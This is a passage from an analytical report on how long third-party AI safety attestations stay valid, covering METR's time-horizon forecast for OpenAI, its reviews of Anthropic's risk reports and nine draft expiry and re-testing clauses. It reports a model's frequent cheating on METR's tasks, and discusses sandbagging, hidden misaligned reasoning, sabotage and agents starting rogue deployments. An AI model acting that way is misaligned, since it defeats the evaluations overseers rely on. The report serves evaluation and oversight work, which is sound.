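This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as its bound.

A simpler calculation shows how much caution the forecast contained. If a time horizon h₀ doubles every d days, then t days after the release it has grown to

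h₀ × 2^((t + 60) / d)

METR had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months over the long run and four months more recently. By mid-April, 150 days after the release, the formula gives about 5 hours 20 minutes at the slower rate and 8 hours 55 minutes at the faster one. The 60-day allowance accounts for about 40% of growth at the faster rate. The remaining gap to 13 hours 25 minutes comes from uncertainty about the growth rate and the starting point.

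METR still had to argue that a 20-hour time horizon would be safe. A model below that level would probably fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the 80% time horizon to be about four times shorter. A tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, because a researcher who spends more than a tenth of the original time checking the AI's code can't work ten times as fast. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on experience with weaker models, and no experiment had shown that danger begins above 20 hours.

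### What OpenAI told METR

The forecast also rested on OpenAI's unverified assurances. Some describe how OpenAI trained the model, so later changes can't make them false, though they could have been false from the start. Others describe how OpenAI was using the model or what it knew in November 2025, and these could have become outdated as soon as the next day.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted | Could it change within six months? |
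|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | No |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, and OpenAI knew no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | No, but later models could differ |
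| OpenAI had no better evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically | Yes, if OpenAI found new evidence or techniques |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to do sabotage | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions | Yes, if OpenAI gave it new work |
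| The assumptions behind the 20-hour bound were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | Readers can't tell |

METR chose the 60-day allowance before OpenAI had told it anything about internal models. It later received confidential information that it says justified the 20-hour bound, but a reader has to trust METR on this.

None of the assurances, as METR summarizes them, required OpenAI to report a later change. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. If OpenAI had told METR in January about a breakthrough in training, METR might have had good reason to suspend its conclusion but no right to explain why.

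### Why METR tied the conclusion to time and compute

In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR concluded that further "incremental development" was unlikely to be dangerous. It defined this as an improvement no greater than that from o3 to GPT-5, without important changes in the model's architecture or in what it could do with its tools and access.

METR came to see this definition as circular. To find out whether the conclusion covers a new model, someone has to measure how much more capable the model is, and by then they no longer need the old conclusion. METR now thinks evaluators should define such conditions by inputs, such as calendar time and growth in compute. A reader can check the date without testing anything, and the developer knows how much compute it has used.

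METR put a date on its new conclusion, but it excluded "exceptional" algorithmic breakthroughs and "particularly large" increases in compute without giving a size for either. If an OpenAI model had far exceeded the forecast, METR could have said either that the forecast was wrong or that it no longer applied because of a breakthrough. A stated limit, such as a fourfold increase in training compute, would have removed some of this ambiguity. An algorithmic breakthrough is harder to define in advance, and outsiders may not learn of it until they see its effects.

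### Did the forecast hold?

METR added three newer OpenAI models to its public tracker during the six months: GPT-5.2 on 4 February, GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February and GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026. The log doesn't give their measurements, so it can't confirm that each model stayed below 13 hours 25 minutes. But METR didn't add a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable until 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It would probably have needed the warning sooner if an OpenAI model had already passed 16 hours.

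In June 2026, a month after the forecast expired, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though only by counting the model's frequent cheating as failure. Sol came after the models covered by the forecast, so an estimate below the 20-hour bound also makes it less likely that those models had exceeded it. The tracker still had no value for GPT-5.5 in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

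METR's forecast did not cover Anthropic, whose models raised the overall frontier during the same six months. Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, came close to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI. METR never claimed that its conclusion set a limit for the whole industry.

METR also changed its test suite during the forecast period. In January 2026 it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with the new tasks. METR found that the new values generally fell within the old intervals, but GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%. If the starting point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had risen as much, the same forecast would have reached about 20 hours 50 minutes, above METR's bound. A prediction made in hours on the old suite therefore can't be compared directly with results from the new one.

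### A bound that the test could barely reach

METR knew in November 2025 that its tasks might be too easy to measure very strong models. To see how long a time horizon the suite could measure, it constructed a hypothetical agent with the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven faulty tasks. METR considered these figures biased upwards because they combine the luckiest results of many agents, but even so, both were below 20 hours.

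The larger suite introduced in January did not solve the problem. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to bracket its capabilities, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that, of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, so METR might have been unable to distinguish an OpenAI model at 25 hours from one at 15.

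The most direct evidence comes from a different exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it highly robust. This agrees with the November forecast that OpenAI's models would be unable to defend the resources they needed for rogue replication.

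METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found the same agents stronger on software projects where progress was easy to check. They were completing projects that take experts days or weeks. On one benchmark, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the source code, a task much like rebuilding the Flash game. METR did not give a success rate for these projects or say which company's agents had completed them. Still, the projects suggest that 20 hours was too low a limit for some kinds of work, even though the conclusion about risk seems to have been right.

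One successful forecast is also weak evidence for the method. A well-calibrated 97.5th-percentile forecast holds 97.5% of the time, but a much worse one could still hold 80% of the time. A single success therefore raises the odds that the method is the better of the two by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.975 / 0.8). The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the risk was low, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

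### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May 2026, exactly six months after the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. METR calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies release. The report describes the risk from the agents that the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

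METR set no date after which readers should stop relying on its finding about those four weeks. The finding doesn't expire as a description of that period, but it was already two months old when METR published it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months" and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR says its broader access let it state a bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The companies also had no right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas OpenAI had a right of approval in November. But they could redact non-public information, and any of them could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it. If a company is missing from the next round, readers may not know whether it declined an invitation, withdrew, or was never asked.

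### Reviews that cover a particular version

In October 2025, METR also reviewed Anthropic's own risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic argued that its assessment of low sabotage risk also applied to future models within a specified scope (METR, 2025). Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report made a narrower claim about automated research, covering only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that this claim does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for a month when METR published the review on 8 May.

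METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections. One correction concerned a survey of 16 employees, on which Anthropic mainly relied because its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. Anthropic wrote that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher, but one participant had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant issue in the original review and dropped it from the updated one.

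METR (2026) recommends the original to readers and promises another review if Anthropic's revised text differs in ways that materially affect METR's opinion. METR handled its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in much the same way, with one version for the text of 11 February and another for that of 3 March. Dating each version makes clear which text METR reviewed. But an updated review written before the corrections exist is conditional on them, and a reader who saw only that version would read in its summary that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

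In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The lowest option in the employee survey was "<50% chance", which doesn't rule out a 40% chance. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use gets stronger over time, while a failed attempt to reach a threshold becomes less convincing as better methods appear.

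In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after the date it described. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR had also seen a private version of Anthropic's report and found that the public one "overall understates" how fast development was accelerating.

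### Anthropic's models improve twice as fast

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Thezvi quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

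METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but is very uncertain about that figure. Employees who used the strongest internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that would exceed the tenfold speed-up in METR's 2025 threat model, but METR regards the polls as very weak evidence and notes that individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

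Readers can't check most of the case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which could exaggerate the acceleration.

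Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from a jump at Mythos.

### What faster progress does to an expiry date

If M's margin would last six months at the old pace, it lasts 6 / a months when progress speeds up by a factor of a. That is about three months at METR's central estimate of 1.9, two months at the high value of 3, and about four and a half months at the low value of 1.3.

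METR's 2025 forecast would have been similarly sensitive to a faster pace. Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours takes about 2.9 doublings. With a doubling every four months and the 60-day allowance, a typical OpenAI model would have reached 20 hours after more than nine months. If the pace had doubled on the day METR signed, the model would have reached 20 hours in less than five months, before the conclusion expired.

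Both calculations assume that a dangerous skill improves in step with the general index, which may not be true. METR's finding also concerns only Anthropic, but it still means that readers can't rely on a date alone. A six-month limit is useful only if someone with access to the developer can tell readers how much progress is likely in that time.

### What can only a statement about one model establish?

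METR argues that periodic assessments of companies are much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Anthropic's timeline supports this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. METR's review of the February Risk Report took two months from start to publication. At these rates, an evaluator who reviewed Anthropic's models one at a time would always be describing a model the company had already surpassed.

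For someone who uses a particular model, though, a company assessment can't replace a test of that model. A hospital that has M on its own computers needs to know what M can do, and it can't learn that from a finding that the developer's newest agents pose a low risk. Company assessments also depend on individual tests. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, along with what the companies told it. Other evaluators with access to the same weights can find an error in one model's test result, but they can't repeat 15 confidential interviews.

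METR has continued to evaluate single models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its company assessments are the better guide to risks that arise inside a company before release. For customers, the better guide depends on whether they keep the version that was tested. If the hospital keeps the exact weights that the evaluator tested, faster training at the developer doesn't make M's attestation go out of date sooner, though better scaffolds still can. If the hospital always switches to the latest version of M, the attestation may be out of date within weeks.

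## How can an attestation state its own expiry and re-testing conditions?

An attestation can name the configuration it covers, give an end date, list the events that change its status, and state who must report them. Most of this is ordinary contract drafting. The harder parts are picking an end date the evidence supports and describing those events precisely without revealing a result the evaluator meant to keep secret. The terms also have to work when the developer is reluctant to report a change and the evaluator fears losing access.

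Brundage and colleagues make the fullest proposal for keeping findings current. They want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and to define what counts as a material change. The auditor would either keep a live record of whether those conditions still hold or set a time limit. Slow-moving matters such as a company's governance would be reviewed once or twice a year, with a separate review after a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings and API behaviour continuously. But they concede there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should require a new certification, so whoever writes an attestation has to set that threshold.

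### Nine clauses for model M

The clauses below are original drafts that no evaluator has tried. They concern the hypothetical model M, which its developer hosts. M scored 40% on a secret test with a threshold of 60%, and the evaluator signs the attestation on 1 March.

1. Configuration. The ceiling claim covers the weights with the attached hash, without fine-tuning by customers, in any scaffold public on 1 March, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task. It assumes that the weights stay secret.
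2. End date. The attestation ends on 1 October. Until then, the evaluator also expects M to stay below 60% with scaffolds and methods that become public after 1 March.
3. Events that void. The evaluator voids the claim on confirming that M has reached 60% in the covered configuration. If the weights leave the developer's control, the claim is void for those copies.
4. Events that limit or suspend. The evaluator suspends the claim for the model in use if the developer changes the weights, adds a tool or raises a limit beyond clause 1, or if anyone finds a serious fault in the test or a false assurance behind the claim. If only particular customers make a change, the evaluator limits the claim to the configuration in clause 1.
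5. Measured trigger. Each month the evaluator runs M on a public stand-in test with the strongest new public scaffold. If M's score has risen by 14 points or more since signing, the evaluator suspends the claim. After a smaller rise, the evaluator recalculates the end date but never moves it later.
6. Notice. The developer reports planned changes 15 business days before they take effect, unplanned changes within two business days of discovering them, and a suspected theft within 24 hours. On the first day of each month, a named officer signs a full description of the current configuration. If the description is five business days late, the evaluator suspends the claim.
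7. Decision. The evaluator alone decides the status. The developer may publish an objection and ask a second evaluator to review the decision, but a suspension continues during the review.
8. Partial re-test. Before lifting a suspension, the evaluator runs every question that M failed, with the change in place and the same number of attempts as before, and repeats ten questions in the original configuration as a control. If the weights have changed, the re-test covers every dangerous skill in the attestation, whatever the purpose of the training.
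9. Status. The evaluator publishes each change of status, with its date and reason, within one business day and without needing the developer's approval.

Clause 1 has to be exact because a test result shows little about other conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. A narrow clause is safer for the evaluator but less useful to readers. If clause 1 covered only the evaluator's own scaffold, a hospital that runs M in different software would learn almost nothing from it.

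Clause 2 adds a forecast to the ceiling claim. If a method invented in June raises M to 60%, the forecast was wrong, and the evaluator limits the claim to the methods that were public on 1 March.

The 15 business days in clause 6 give the evaluator time for a partial re-test while the developer can still postpone the change. The monthly description is meant to prevent the piecemeal reporting that misled the FAA about the Boeing 737 MAX.

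Clause 7 leaves the decision to the evaluator because the developer is harmed by any delay. Brundage and colleagues suggest rapid independent mediation for disputes about access, which would also suit disputes about an attestation's status. But if an appeal lifted the suspension, a developer could appeal every time just to gain a few weeks.

A re-test also needs good records from the original test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers, notes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical model version and everything from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and that these are often hard to obtain. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, can affect the result too. The evaluator should therefore store all of these on the day of signing. If the control questions in clause 8 produce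 very different results the second time, the test conditions have probably changed, and the evaluator can't attribute a new score to the new tool.

Readers also need somewhere to look up an attestation's current status. METR's *Updates* page lists its statements with dates and short descriptions but doesn't mark which are still current. However, METR (2026) attached an appendix explaining the differences to each version of its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which is good practice for any superseded statement. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Such a page should also give the date when someone last checked each entry, because an abandoned page would otherwise go on listing M's claim as current.

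### Working out the end date

The evaluator can calculate how long the attestation should last from the margin and the expected rate of improvement:

months of validity = (margin − allowance for error) / expected gain per month

M has a margin of 20 points, an allowance of 6 points and an expected gain of 2 points a month, so its attestation would last (20 − 6) / 2 = 7 months, from 1 March to 1 October. If the expected gain were 4 points a month, the attestation would last 3.5 months and end in mid-June.

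The 6 points allow for chance. On a 250-question test, a score of 40% has a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side, because 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 250) is about 0.06. With only 100 questions, the interval would widen to almost 10 points on either side, and the attestation would last about five months. The allowance does not cover poor elicitation, so an evaluator who suspects that more work on the prompts would have added 4 points should subtract those too, which would cut the seven months to five.

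The expected gain is much harder to estimate, and the figure of 2 points a month is invented. Since a change of weights suspends M's claim anyway, the figure only has to cover gains from better ways of running the same weights. An evaluator could estimate it by testing an older open-weight model every few months with the best public scaffold available at the time. The weights stay fixed, so any lasting rise in its score must come from the methods.

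The rate can also change while an attestation is in force. METR estimates that Anthropic's model development has sped up 1.9 times. If work on scaffolds sped up by the same factor, M's seven months would shrink to 3.7. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though METR has no confidence in that conclusion.

A more basic objection draws on Cotra (2026), who argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk of losing control of AI over a period of months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more capable. This is a serious problem for a dated conclusion about everything a company might build, such as METR's forecast of November 2025. It matters less for M's end date, because a breakthrough in training would not change M's weights, though a much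 stronger AI might still write a much better scaffold for M.

The formula also assumes that the threshold stays at 60% and that M gains points steadily. Gains can come all at once, as the 36-point gap between two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 shows, so M's attestation needs a trigger based on measurement as well as an expiry date.

### When a new scaffold ends the validity early

Suppose a new public scaffold appears on 1 May and adds 15 points to M's score on the stand-in test. This exceeds the 14-point trigger, so the evaluator suspends the claim five months before its end date. If M gained as much on the secret test, it would score 55%, and with 6 points of measurement error its true score could be as high as 61%.

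The claim isn't void, because nobody has yet seen M reach 60% on the secret test. A gain on the stand-in may also poorly predict the gain on the secret test. The evaluator can check this before signing by running M on both tests with a weak scaffold and a strong one. If the strong scaffold adds 10 points on the stand-in but 5 on the secret test, a later gain of 15 points on the stand-in probably means a gain of 7 or 8 on the secret test. The evaluator could then set a higher trigger.

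A smaller gain brings the end date forward. If M has gained g points in the t months since signing, and the evaluator still expects 2 points a month, the new end date in months after signing is

t + (14 − g) / 2

After a gain of 8 points in two months, the attestation would end in month 5 instead of month 7. If M had gained nothing in two months, the same formula would extend the attestation to month 9. Clause 5 rules out that extension, because two months without a gain are little evidence that the next scaffold will also be weak.

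To lift the suspension, the evaluator tests M with the new scaffold on the 150 questions it failed before. If M solves 20 of them, its score is at most 48% (120 of 250), and the margin is 12 points. The evaluator can then sign a new attestation, which replaces the old one and lasts (12 − 6) / 2 = 3 months.

### From event to status

An event's effect depends on what the evaluator tested and what the claim covers. Each cell in this table describes when an event leads to the status at the top of its column.

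| Event | Unaffected | Limited | Suspended | Void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | A compressed or safety-tuned version passes a short re-test | The developer distils M into another model, which the claim doesn't cover | The developer changes the weights in any other way | The new version reaches 60% |
| New tools | The tool adds nothing beyond what the evaluator tested | One customer connects M to a private database | A widely available tool could use up the margin | M reaches 60% with a tool that the claim covered |
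| Larger budgets | Users stay within the tested tokens and attempts | A few users spend more | The developer raises its limit while M's score is still rising with budget | M reaches 60% within the covered budget |
| Better elicitation | The new method adds nothing on the questions M failed | A method invented after signing lifts M to 60% | A new method sets off the measured trigger | A method the claim covered lifts M to 60% |
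| Fine-tuning access | The evaluator tested stronger fine-tuning than the service allows | Only selected customers get access, and the claim still holds for the standard version | Customers can fine-tune M in ways the evaluator didn't test | A fine-tuned version reaches 60% by means the claim covered |
| Release of the weights | Never, for downloaded copies | The evaluator had tried worst-case fine-tuning, so the claim holds for that budget and those methods | The evaluator had removed refusals but not trained M further | The claim depended on refusals, filters or secret weights |
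| Theft of the weights | For customers of the hosted model | For stolen copies, if the evaluator had tried worst-case fine-tuning | For stolen copies, while the developer investigates a suspected theft | For stolen copies, if the claim assumed secret weights |

If two events fall in different columns, the more serious status should always apply. For example, if the developer adds a tool that triggers suspension and a tester shows that M reached 60% by covered means, the claim is void.

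### How a trigger can give away a secret score

Evaluators sometimes publish only a conclusion, such as "below the threshold", and keep the score secret. A precise end date can then undo the secrecy. A reader who knows the evaluator's formula can work backwards:

margin = months of validity × expected gain per month + allowance for error

A seven-month attestation would show that M's margin was 20 points and its score 40%, while a two-month attestation would mean a margin of 10 points and a score of 50%. Someone who wanted to misuse a model could choose the one with the shortest attestation. The 14-point trigger in clause 5 gives the same information, since adding back the 6 points for error gives 20. If the evaluator publishes the score but keeps the threshold secret, the reader can calculate the threshold, and a developer could then try to keep its next model's score just under it.

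Keeping the trigger confidential only delays this. Suppose readers see that a scaffold that adds 8 points on the stand-in test leaves M's claim in force, but one that adds 11 suspends it. They can infer that the trigger is between 8 and 11 points, the margin between 14 and 17, and the score between 43% and 46%.

METR had a similar problem with its November assessment of Anthropic, because it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

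Several methods can reduce the leak, but all have drawbacks. The figures are based on an assumed gain of 2 points a month and an assumed allowance of 6 points.

| Remedy | What outsiders can still infer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score and threshold | Everything | Misusers can compare models |
| Give every model three months | The margin was at least 12 points | M needs seven tests in 21 months instead of three |
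| Pick a random end date between three months and the calculated one | A lower limit on the margin | M's attestation lasts five months on average instead of seven |
| Keep the triggers confidential | A rough margin, after a few decisions | Readers can't check that the evaluator applies them |

When revealing the test questions would be dangerous but revealing the score would not, the simplest remedy is to publish the score. M's evaluator published the 40% and the 60%, so the clauses reveal nothing new.

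When the score has to stay secret, a standard validity period reveals the least about it. But a model with a margin below 12 points can't get an attestation, so readers may guess that a model without one has too small a margin, although developers also go without attestations for other reasons, such as cost.

The evaluator can combine a standard period with confidential triggers and make the triggers partly checkable. On the day of signing, it publishes a hash of the trigger, which commits it to a number without revealing it. It has to add a long random string before computing the hash, because otherwise anyone could hash every number from 1 to 100 to find the match. After the attestation ends, the evaluator publishes the number and the string, and readers can check that it kept to its rule. If the score is still sensitive, a second evaluator can do the check in private.

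A hash doesn't show that the evaluator chose a sensible trigger. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants outside scientists to read the evidence and form their own views, partly so they can judge whether the evaluator is competent. Confidential triggers make that harder, so evaluators should use them only for results that would help someone do harm, not just because a developer wants to keep the score from its customers.

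### Why a developer may not report a change

A developer that reports a change to M may face a suspension, a delay and the cost of a re-test, while one that says nothing keeps a valid attestation unless someone notices. Brundage and colleagues point out that monitoring for changes also helps companies avoid making a model worse by accident. But a ceiling claim fails when a model gets better, which the developer usually wants.

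Under clause 6, the claim is suspended if the developer doesn't send the monthly description. If the description leaves out a change, a named person has signed a false statement. The evaluator can compare the description with the hash of the weights in use, if it has access to them, or watch the public API for unexplained changes. For audits at the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues add accounts of computing use, which could expose models that auditors have never seen, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also say that nobody can yet carry out audits at those levels.

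Employees may be the first to know that a description is false, but they take a risk by telling an evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni writes that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A contract could reduce this fear by naming the facts that any employee may give the evaluator, such as whether the weights or limits have changed.

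### When the evaluator has something to lose

An evaluator that withdraws a statement embarrasses the company that gave it access. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the findings, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still think future work or continued access depends on a favourable result. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to apply in AI because there are so few leading developers.

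Other funding doesn't remove the pressure. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

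The right to change an attestation's status should be separate from the right to publish a full report. A developer may have good reasons to redact technical details, but a status such as "suspended" rarely reveals a trade secret. The evaluator can publish the new status the same day and negotiate over the longer explanation afterwards.

Evaluators can also suspend an attestation too quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against over-reacting to changes, and the risk is greatest for models close to the threshold. When a model scores around 40% on a stand-in test with 250 questions, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 4.4 points. M's 14-point trigger would almost never go off by chance. But a model with a margin of only 10 points would need a 4-point trigger, which would go off by chance in nearly one comparison in five, and readers would soon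 learn to ignore the suspensions.

Repeating both runs before suspending would reduce false alarms to about 3% but take a few more days. A larger stand-in test would also help, but it would need about 1,300 questions to reduce the rate to 2% with a single comparison. If neither option is practical, the evaluator should not sign a forward-looking claim for that model, but can still publish the score as a record of the test.

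The Frontier Model Forum's report also describes assessors who mostly repeat tests that gave surprising, safety-critical or borderline results, and it suggests that a narrower check may be enough for a model far below the threshold. Some reviews examine the conditions under which a safety claim holds. But in the report, developers bring in assessors at the times most likely to produce useful results, and an evaluator who depends on an invitation can't carry out the monthly checks in clause 5 unless the model is available to the public.

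### Can evaluators inside the company keep findings current?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, both signed a voluntary White House accord with four other companies, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that evaluators working inside the companies could observe training and speak with staff, so they might see a new checkpoint before anyone sends notice of it.

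Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or the model's architecture. They are therefore well placed to notice further training or a new internal scaffold, but probably not the tools that customers connect to a model.

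Whether these evaluators could withdraw a statement depends on their contracts. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need approval to publish, so it could not meet clause 9 unless its terms changed. Evaluators in the two higher tiers, including METR in the highest, can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but these evaluators can challenge them in public.

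Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, might hesitate to void a statement if doing so could harm its other work with Anthropic. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

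OpenAI had announced fewer details. In October, CNBC reported that the company was still finalising contracts with its assessors.

The terms Reuters describes cover access and publication, but not how long a finding stays valid. A company that dislikes a suspension might also end the arrangement, since its pledge is voluntary. A tenth clause in M's attestation could discourage this by requiring the evaluator to suspend the claim, and publish the reason, if the developer ends the evaluator's access before the end date. The developer would then lose the valid attestation it was trying to protect.
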